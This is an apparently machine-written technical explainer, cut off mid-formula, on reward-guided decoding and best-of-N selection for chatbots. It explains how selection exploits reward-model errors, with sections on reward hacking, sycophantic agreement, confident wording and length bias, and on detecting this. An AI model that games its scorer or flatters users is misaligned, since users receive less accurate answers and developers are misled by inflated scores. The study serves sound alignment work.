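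Guidance also needs k reward calculations for every token. If the scorer reprocessed the whole reply each time, a 50-token reply with k = 10 would require it to process 12,750 tokens, not counting the conversation. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduced this to 500 by using a scorer that reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its stored results for earlier tokens. With GPT-2 Small as the scorer, guidance multiplied the computation needed for generation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Deng and Raffel tested the method on toxicity and sentiment, which a small model can probably judge more easily than the quality of a chat reply.

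### Scoring an unfinished reply

A reward model trained on complete replies may be useless on partial ones, because its training loss depends only on the score at the last token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished replies any scores without changing the loss. For example, it could score every unfinished reply zero, and guidance would then have no effect until the final token.

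Real reward models can do barely better than guessing when they score unfinished replies. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) gave ordinary reward models only the first half of each reply in a pair. They identified the better reply 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for complete replies. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that for replies longer than 128 tokens, the reward for the first third had little correlation with the reward for the whole. Partial scores do work in some systems, including Sun and colleagues' early rejection, so developers need to test their own reward model on partial replies.

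A value function scores an unfinished reply by estimating the average final reward if the reference model writes the rest. "Oh no, I'm sorry" is a poor reply by itself, but it could become candidate A, with a reward of 0.8, or candidate B, with a reward of 1.5. If these were the only two possible endings and were equally likely, its value would be 1.15.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained value functions in two ways. In the first, the reference model completes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the value function learns to predict that score from every opening part of the reply. Each score reflects only one possible ending, but over many replies the predictions approach the average. The second method uses the fact that the value of an unfinished reply is the average of its possible values one token later:

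V(reply so far) = sum, over all next tokens, of p(token) × V(reply so far + token)

The value function learns to satisfy this equation, and at the end of a reply it learns to match the actual reward. This method can learn from replies that another model or a person wrote.

Multiplying each token's probability by exp(w × V) gives the best trade-off between value and KL divergence for that one token, but it doesn't exactly reproduce the reward-tilted distribution of whole replies. Doing so would require averaging exp(reward/β) over every possible ending, and Rashid and colleagues point out that the number of endings grows exponentially with length.

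An ordinary reward model can also learn to score partial replies. Rashid and colleagues train theirs on pairs of partial replies, giving each one the label of its complete reply. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, one for the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy on the first half of a reply rose to 89% for a scorer with 32 billion parameters, with no loss on complete replies. It reached only 74% with 8 billion parameters and 58% with 1.7 billion. The lower accuracy of small scorers is a problem for token-level guidance, which calls the scorer too often to use a large one.

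*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores an opening by its best possible ending. "Oh no, I'm sorry" would then score 1.5. This makes sense if later guidance can lead the reply to that ending, but it overrates openings whose good endings are rare. The method also reduces computation by not running the scorer separately for each possible next token.

### Choosing a block at a time

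Guidance can also work on blocks of text. The language model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the value function picks the best, and the process repeats from there. If a block is as long as the whole reply, this is best-of-N.

Selection accumulates from block to block. A 50-token reply has four blocks of up to 16 tokens. With K = 4, Mudgal and colleagues' upper bound on the KL divergence is four times the best-of-4 figure, or 2.5 nats. Best-of-N would need about 34 candidates to reach that bound. Choosing block by block therefore selects strongly while sampling few tokens, which helps only if the value function is accurate.

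Mudgal and colleagues tested this on two rewards. The first was the length of the reply, which needs no human judgement, and blockwise selection with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. The second was helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, judged by a larger language model. Token-level guidance improved the replies little, while blockwise selection improved them substantially but did not match best-of-N at the same divergence. A likely reason is that the value functions identified the better of two complete replies only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Longer blocks worked better, up to 32 tokens, the longest tested.

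The same researchers found that blockwise selection and best-of-4 did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness when both generated the same amount of text (K = 4) with a chatbot already trained on preferences. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger advantage for blockwise selection on Anthropic's prompts, where four continuations per 16-token block beat best-of-16. Its measure was the lowest of several reward scores, though, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better reply.

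### Token-level guidance compared with best-of-N

Two sets of experiments compare token-level guidance with best-of-N on chat-like prompts, but best-of-N uses far more computation in both. The last column estimates what best-of-2 would have achieved. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-2 should achieve 37% of best-of-10's gain and 24% of best-of-64's.

| Test | Ordinary reply | Guided reply | Best-of-N | Estimate for best-of-2 |
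|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues, helpful and harmless dialogue (reward) | −1.42 | −0.88 | 0.17 (N = 10) | −0.84 |
| Rashid and colleagues, general instructions (reward) | −0.18 | 0.21 | 1.15 (N = 10) | 0.31 |
| Lin and Zhang, helpfulness prompts (judge's score) | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 (N = 64) | 8.18 |

The first two rows show guidance with a scorer trained on partial replies. The third comes from *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which tested the ARGS method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a recent reward model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge.

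In all three tests, guidance did about as well as best-of-2 probably would have. It took somewhat less computation in Rashid and colleagues' dialogue test, where the scorer was 20 times smaller than the chatbot and added 47%, compared with 100% for a second candidate. In the test on summarising Reddit posts, which used a smaller language model, guidance added 430% but slightly outscored best-of-10.

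Lin and Zhang's method intervenes only where the language model is uncertain about the next token. It calculates which token would most increase the reward, inserts it, lets the model continue, and keeps the best of several attempts. They report that it matches or beats earlier methods across their tests of safety, helpfulness and reasoning. An older method that used the same kind of calculation to alter the whole reply scored 7.34 for helpfulness, worse than no guidance, and often produced incoherent text.

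### Revising complete drafts

A chatbot can also use the scores to write a better draft. Test-time preference optimisation, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Sample five replies and score them with the reward model.
2. Show the language model the highest- and lowest-scoring replies and ask it to explain why one is better.
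3. Ask it to turn the explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. Have it write five new replies that follow the instructions, and score them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the best and worst replies so far, then send the reply with the highest score.

When a user asked how to get water in the desert, the best draft's strength, according to the critique, was that it listed several methods, and the worst draft's flaw was that it oversimplified. The instructions were then to add more examples and explain the limits of each method. Revision can produce replies that the model would rarely write without such instructions, but it can't add facts the model hasn't learned.

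With two rounds, the system writes 15 replies. GPT-4 preferred the system's final reply to best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to best-of-60 in 57.5%, on prompts that included ordinary instructions and conversations. The system also writes two critiques and two sets of instructions. These add relatively little to the total when replies are long, but if replies average 50 tokens and each of the four extra texts takes 200, the system writes 1,550 tokens, as many as best-of-31.

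Longer replies may explain part of the result. On AlpacaEval 2, two rounds of revision raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 34.9% to 48.5%, but only from 36.9% to 39.1% when the benchmark corrected for length. The comparison with best-of-N used win rates that weren't corrected for length, so best-of-30 might do better against revised replies of the same length. Critiques that ask for more examples and detail could easily make a casual chatbot long-winded.

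The language model also has to be able to interpret the critique and act on it. When Li, Hu and colleagues tried the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward fell from round to round. That model dates from 2024, and a current model of the same size may do better.

### Resampling part of a reply

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, rewrite replies at random instead of following a critique. Their method, QAlign, is a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current state. The state here is a complete reply, and each step has three parts:

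1. Pick a random position in the reply, keep everything before it and have the language model write a new ending.
2. Score the new reply.
3. Accept it with the probability below, or otherwise keep the old one.

min( 1, exp( (new reward − old reward) / β ) × old length / new length )

Suppose the current reply is B and the chain cuts it after "Oh no, I'm sorry". If the new ending turns it into A, the reward falls from 1.5 to 0.8 and the length from 13 words to 11. With β = 0.5, the chain accepts A with probability e^(−1.4) × 13/11, or 29%. If it started at A and proposed B, it would always accept B.

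The sampling already accounts for log-probabilities, as in soft best-of-N. After enough steps, the replies in the chain follow the reward-tilted distribution. As in minimum Bayes risk decoding, QAlign then sends the reply most similar on average to the others, rather than the one with the highest score.

More computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target. Faria and Smith show that adding computation to best-of-N instead acts roughly like lowering β. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises their average by σ²/β. For the driving-test rewards, where σ = 0.64, best-of-16 raises the average as much as tilting with β = 0.36, and best-of-64 as much as tilting with β = 0.27.

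Each new ending replaces about half the reply on average, so QAlign generates about half as many tokens as best-of-N for the same number of samples. However, it has to generate the samples one after another, and neighbouring samples often share an opening. To get from B to C, which begins with "Ugh", the chain has to cut B before its first word and then draw "Ugh". If each word is one token, that happens in fewer than 1% of steps, whereas an independent draw starts with "Ugh" 10% of the time.

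The most relevant test was IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples for each method, QAlign scored 75.4% and best-of-N scored 59.3%. But choosing the most typical of 1,024 ordinary replies, without any reward model, scored 72.6%, so most of QAlign's lead came from sending a typical reply. Hardly any chatbot would use best-of-1,024, either. The other four tests covered maths and questions with definite answers, so QAlign's value for conversation remains uncertain.

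Theory doesn't give a clear reason to abandon best-of-N either. Earlier analyses found it suboptimal because they measured average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that the methods those analyses favoured are themselves suboptimal when measured by win rate, although best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking.

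### Which method suits a live chat

The table gives estimated delays for the invented chat turn from earlier, with 50-token replies and a language model that writes 50 tokens a second. The estimates assume that each critique or set of instructions takes 200 tokens and that token-level guidance makes generation 1.9 times slower, the slowdown Khanov and colleagues measured with a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

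| Method | Tokens the language model writes | Wait before the first word | Wait for the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 200 | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Best-of-16 | 800 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Token-level guidance | 50 | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Four continuations per 16-token block | about 250 | 0.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| QAlign with 16 samples | 425 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
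| Two rounds of revision | 1,550 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |

For replies this short, best-of-N is still the best choice, because it works with an ordinary reward model and the user waits less than two seconds. Blockwise selection becomes attractive when replies are long. With 500-token answers, best-of-4 would keep the user waiting more than ten seconds for the first word, while blockwise selection would still show the first block after half a second. But the developers have to train a value function, and the system can't withdraw a block once the user has seen it. Revision suits requests where users expect to wait, such as drafting a difficult letter.

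## How selection comes to favour the scorer's mistakes

In best-of-N, a candidate can rank first because it is good or because the reward model scores it too high. Usually both contribute, and whether a larger pool helps users depends on how much each contributes.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Every score has two parts:

proxy reward = true reward + error

The error is positive when the reward model overrates a reply and negative when it underrates one. Even if the errors average zero over all the candidates a chatbot writes, they will average above zero over the winners. When two candidates are equally good, the one with the larger error wins, and a slightly worse candidate can win if its error is large enough. Because the score is the sum of a reply's quality and the error, selecting for a high score raises both.

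Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. A reply with proxy reward c then has an expected true reward of

average true reward + (c − average proxy reward) × Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(error) )

where Var is the variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts true reward from proxy reward. If the two variances are equal, half of any lead in score is real. The table shows what this means for best-of-N when the true reward and the error each have a standard deviation of 1.

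| N | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which is not especially bad. Even so, a developer who looked only at its scores would think selection was working twice as well as it was.

In this case a larger N improves true reward less than the scores suggest, but it never does harm. Candidate D in the driving-test example leads C by 0.4 in score, so its expected lead in true reward is 0.2, and D is still the better choice. If real errors followed this pattern, developers could draw as many candidates as their computing resources allowed. Gao and colleagues point out that true reward would then always rise with proxy reward, but in their experiments it eventually fell.

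### When very large errors are not rare enough

One possible cause is that the scorer's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Extreme errors are then much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose one reply in ten is good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The table gives the share of good replies among those scoring above a threshold. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1.

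| Score exceeds | Good replies, normal errors | Good replies, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 47% |
| 3 | 65% | 27% |
| 5 | 92% | 18% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 13% |

A bad reply needs an error above 10 to score above 10, while a good reply needs one above 9. Under the normal distribution, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly every reply that scores above 10 is good. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance is 1 in 729 for an error above 9 and 1 in 1,000 for one above 10. A very high score is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and the share of good replies falls back towards the 10% of ordinary sampling. About one candidate in 1,000 scores above 10 under this distribution, so best-of-1,000 would often send a reply that does.

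Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scorer's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of replies scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all replies as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true reward is unbounded, the average true reward of replies above the threshold instead grows without limit.

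To see whether heavy tails occur in real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also ran an automated search for token strings with unusually high scores. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's usual output, but its log-probability was about −1,340, so best-of-N would never draw it. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main problem for a chatbot, though the researchers tested only two reward models, and a light-tailed score doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error.

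### When the errors follow a pattern

Both calculations assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably false in practice. A reward model learns from typical replies and may overgeneralize from them. For example, Gao and colleagues say that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, without limit.

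Candidate D's warm words could work the same way. Suppose the first two warm words in a reply each add half a point to its true reward, and each further one subtracts half a point. If the training comparisons rarely contained more than two, the reward model may learn to add half a point for every warm word. It would then give a reply with six warm words 3 points for warmth, when the true value is −1. Such replies are rare in ordinary sampling, so the mistake does little harm until selection favours them. Errors of this kind can make the true reward fall even when they are light-tailed.

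None of this requires the chatbot to try to fool the reward model. The reference model writes each candidate in the same way whether the system draws one or 1,000, and it never sees the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for what selection does to any trait of the replies:

change in the share of replies with the trait = N × Cov( trait, U^(N−1) )

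Here the trait is 1 for replies that have it and 0 for the rest, U is a reply's rank between 0 and 1, and Cov is the covariance over ordinary draws. A trait becomes more common if replies with it tend to rank near the top.

Suppose 30% of candidates agree with something false that the user has said. If these candidates are spread evenly over the reward model's ranking, 30% of the replies sent will agree with the user, however many candidates are sampled. If they are spread evenly over the top half, best-of-4 raises the share to 56% and best-of-16 to 60%. If they are spread evenly over the bottom half, best-of-4 cuts it to 4%.

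Gao and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation of the reward model as a separate problem. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate it deliberately, and they warn that their measurements may not hold for a model that can.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To avoid collecting a very large number of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy and scored the winning replies with the gold model.

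The gold score rose at first and later fell. It closely followed the curve

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second is a loss that grows faster than the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

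The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). At twice that d, the gold reward is back to zero, so selection brings no gain. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 in both columns, and converts N to divergence with the usual formula.

| N | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 147 | 1.00 | 0 |
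| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

Doubling β halves the peak reward and moves the peak from 147 candidates to about six. A pool of 64 is close to ideal for the first proxy but loses most of the possible gain for the second, which has the doubled β. Sampling too few candidates is safer than sampling too many, because selection has already achieved 75% of the maximum gain at half the peak's d, which is a quarter of its divergence.

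In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger chatbot didn't exploit the proxy more.

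Results for individual messages are much less orderly than the averages. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| N | Subject of the winning reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
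| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 chose the right answer, but best-of-100 chose nonsense instead. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its gold model, but not the additional gap between the gold model and what people want.

### Noisy labels bring the peak forward

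The gold model labelled its pairs with perfect consistency, whereas human annotators often disagree with one another and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for methods that learn from human feedback, shows how much this matters. Its 13 annotators are different combinations of OpenAI models and prompts, and its developers could flip any share of the labels at random.

With no flipped labels, the win rate of best-of-N kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With 25% flipped, it peaked at about 16 candidates and then fell. Flipping 17.5% was not enough to cause a decline, and flipping 35% made the decline worse. According to Ichihara and colleagues, 25% is about the level of disagreement in real preference data.

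Randomly flipped labels don't favour any kind of reply, so with unlimited data they should make little difference to the ranking a reward model learns. With the 10,000 comparisons in this experiment, they made the model's errors larger, and selection then favoured those errors. Collecting more labels, or several for each pair, should therefore move the peak to a larger N.

A test with human annotators fits this pattern. They supplied the training comparisons and then compared the chatbot's replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The chatbot won 44% of the time without selection, 51% with best-of-16 and 51% with best-of-1,024, so the extra 1,008 candidates did not raise the win rate. The peak at 16 is specific to one 7-billion-parameter model and its training data, and other chatbots will have their own peaks.

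### Length, formatting and confidence

In chat, selection mostly exploits patterns that people reward up to a point. Annotators in the *AlpacaFarm* experiments chose the longer of two replies 62% of the time and replies containing lists 69% of the time. When a reward model trained on their choices selected the replies, the average length grew from 278 characters to 479 with best-of-4, 565 with best-of-16 and 680 with best-of-128.

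Some of that growth may be worthwhile. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and that in one study the reward rose little beyond about 100 tokens. Most casual replies are shorter than that, so extra words still raise their scores.

Formatting and jargon cause similar errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that favour technical terms that add nothing, and bullet points where prose would suit the message better. For example, a reward model might favour three bullet points on coping with disappointment in a chat about a failed driving test. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies the number of paragraphs as another source of bias.

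Current reward models make some of these mistakes less often and others in reverse. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four then at or near the top of *RewardBench 2* and an older one based on a small network called DeBERTa. The length test used school maths problems and compared a wrong answer with a right one that was either about as long or padded from about 170 words to 480. The older model did no better than chance on answers of normal length but usually chose the right one once it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. On open-ended requests with 64 candidates each, the correlation between length and reward within a pool averaged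 only 0.10 in absolute value, so choosing replies with a good recent reward model may not make them much longer.

The preference for confident wording is harder to remove. The same researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When they added it to the right answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models scored the unhedged one higher, although the hedged one is less misleading.

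This is a problem for best-of-N because candidates differ in how much doubt they express. If the fee for a driving test has changed since the chatbot's training, some candidates may state the old fee without a caveat, and others may tell the user to check it. The replies that tell the user to check are better, but the reward model will tend to rank them lower. Over many conversations, the chatbot will sound surer of its facts than the reference model without being more accurate.

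Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to replies that resembled the writing of particular language models. This matters less for best-of-N than for comparing different chatbots, because all the candidates in best-of-N come from one model.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To find its source, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though more truthful replies were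 also more likely to be chosen.

They then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 common misconceptions as user messages and compared the model's scores for replies that corrected the user and replies that convincingly agreed. The model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable at choosing the truthful reply as the misconceptions became harder.

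The best-of-N experiment used a version of Claude 1.3 that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. It wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the preference model chose one. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies first would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because the remaining pools contained no truthful reply. In about half of these conversations, then, the preference model ranked a sycophantic reply above a truthful one.

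Selection still made this chatbot more truthful, but much less than it could have. In a separate test, the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from a model without those instructions. Choosing from more replies made that model less likely to change a correct answer to match the user's opinion or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Shapira and colleagues explain how best-of-N can reduce sycophancy on some messages and increase it on others. For each message that contained a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of messages. As N grew, best-of-N made the chatbot more sycophantic on those messages and less sycophantic on the rest. Average sycophancy over all messages can therefore fall even as it rises on a large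 minority of them.

Fein and colleagues measured the problem in recent reward models. They used only questions that each model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggestion to the user's message. The table shows how often each model then gave its top score to the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
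| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Skywork-Llama-8B led *RewardBench 2*, but a user's mistaken suggestion still changed its verdict on almost a third of the questions it could answer. These questions have definite answers. When a user says that the examiner was unfair, the reward model can't check the claim, so agreement may influence its score even more, though this experiment can't show that.

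Two recent papers argue that preference data are less to blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared several open models at successive stages of training and concluded that most sycophancy arises before preference training begins.

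If that is right, much of the sycophancy in a best-of-N chatbot is already in the candidates. A good reward model could remove some of it, as it did in the tests with up to 32 replies. According to Shapira and colleagues' formula, for a given gap in scores between agreeing and correcting replies, selection has the largest effect when the pool is evenly split between the two, and no effect when every candidate agrees with the user.

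### Whether best-of-N is the right rule

Theorists agree that best-of-N can exploit errors but disagree about whether another rule would do much better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a rule by the average true reward of the replies it sends. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over ordinary draws. Compared with some better distribution of replies, best-of-N falls short by at most about

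R × C × ln(R/ε²) / N + √( N × ε² )

where R is the largest possible reward and C grows as the better distribution relies more on replies that the reference model rarely writes. The formula leaves out constant factors and applies once N is large enough relative to C.

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent reply. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a rare reply up to N times more likely. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates one reply in 1,000 by one point. Its average squared error is only 0.001, but best-of-1,000 draws at least one overrated reply 63% of the time.

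Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in some cases. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.01, the shortfall is 0.046 instead of 0.01. They propose a more cautious selection rule that achieves the smaller shortfall and doesn't get worse as N grows. Best-of-N can match it when no reply is many times more likely under the better distribution than under the reference model, but they expect this to be rare.

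Sriraman and Block reach a different conclusion, although Block co-wrote both papers. They judge a rule by its win rate against a fresh draw from the reference model. They measure error as the share of random pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the true reward, counting ties as half. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among rules that draw and score candidates. Their bound has a term that grows with N, so reward hacking remains possible when N is too large.

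The two results differ mainly because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a win. Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare replies with a very high true reward. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is worth 500 points and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. A rule that sent the exceptional reply a tenth of the time, and ordinary ones otherwise, would raise the average reward by about 50 points but the win rate only from 50% to 55%. A rule that misses such replies is therefore far from optimal on average reward but close to optimal on win rate. When every reply is either right or wrong, the two measures coincide, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N optimal.

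Squared error and ranking error also measure different things. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, so best-of-N still sends the same reply. Sriraman and Block argue that ranking error suits reward models better, because these models learn from comparisons and their scores may have no meaningful true scale. But a low ranking error guarantees nothing about the average true reward.

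Win rate is the more natural standard for most chat, because developers learn about quality by asking people which reply is better. But it is a poor standard for rare, serious failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point, but the harm could outweigh all the small improvements in other conversations.

A developer can't use either theory to choose N. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the reward-hacking term is at least N times the ranking error once that error is below about a third. With an error of 5%, the term reaches 1 by N = 20. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is then uninformative. Reward models for chat probably misrank more than 5% of pairs.

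Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that avoids the decline. The system draws N candidates and sends one at random from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. With M = 16 and N = 160, it picks at random from the ten highest-scoring candidates. However large N becomes, no reply is much more than M times as likely to be sent as in ordinary sampling, so a larger pool doesn't increase exposure to rare errors. But developers have to tune M as carefully as N, and the system has to draw more candidates. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever developers can tune N directly.

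## Finding and limiting exploitation of the scorer

As N grows, best-of-N sends replies with a higher average proxy reward, whether or not those replies are better for users. To tell whether selection is helping users, a developer needs a second measure that wasn't used to choose the replies.

### Plotting the score against an independent measure

For the basic check, the developer draws a pool of replies to each of a few hundred real conversations, scores them, and plots the winner's average proxy reward and its average quality by the independent measure against N, the number of candidates. If the reward rises while quality stays flat, the extra candidates are wasted, and if quality falls, they are making the chatbot worse.

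Human ratings are the best independent measure of reply quality. A strong LLM judge or a larger reward model costs less, but if it learned from the same comparisons as the scorer, it may have the same faults. Its ratings would then rise with the scorer's even if the replies weren't improving.

It isn't necessary to run best-of-N separately for every N. OpenAI's method of averaging over all smaller pools, which gave the expected reward earlier, works just as well for ratings. Rank the M replies in a pool from 1 for the lowest score to M for the highest. If no scores tie, the reply at rank i wins this share of the possible pools of size N:

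weight = C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reply wins when the other N − 1 members of the pool all come from the i − 1 replies ranked below it. The estimated quality of best-of-N is the sum of each reply's rating times its weight.

Suppose a rater gives the four driving-test replies 3, 7, 8 and 4 out of 10.

| N | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Average reward | Average rating |
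|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.63 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 2.03 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.20 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 4.0 |

For best-of-2, the rating is 7 × 1/6 + 8 × 2/6 + 4 × 3/6, or 5.8. In the table, the score rises with each increase in N, but the rating peaks at N = 2. One conversation is too little evidence, so the developer averages these figures over the whole set. The estimate for N = 4 also depends on a single rating, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest N being considered.

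The same weights apply to anything a program can count, and this check needs no ratings. Replies B and C ask the user a question. The share of selected replies that ask one is 50% with one or two candidates, 25% with three and zero with four. If a real chatbot showed the same trend, its developers would know that selection was removing questions.

### Reading the highest-scoring replies

The curves show that something is wrong but not what. A useful sample is the 50 winners with the highest scores, each beside an ordinary reply to the same message, plus the replies on which the scorer and the raters disagree most. Things to look for include:

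- a second half that adds nothing to the first
- bullet points or headings in a casual conversation
- praise, or agreement with a claim that the chatbot can't check
- a fact stated flatly when other candidates in the pool express doubt
- the same opening, joke or phrase in many different conversations
- careful-looking steps that lead to a wrong answer
- anything ordinary replies contain that the winners have lost, such as questions or humour

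Wrong answers can be hard to spot. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a maths problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. One reply had four tidy numbered steps but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 replies. Someone skimming it might have missed the error, so whoever reads the sample should check the facts.

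### Estimating quality from one rating per conversation

Rating every reply in every pool is expensive, but a chat service may already have logs in which users rated the one reply they saw. In October 2026, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, showed how to estimate the quality of best-of-N from such logs. The logged replies must be ordinary ones, sent without selection. For each conversation, the developer draws M more replies from the same model and scores them all. The estimate for that conversation is

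V + w × (actual rating − predicted rating)

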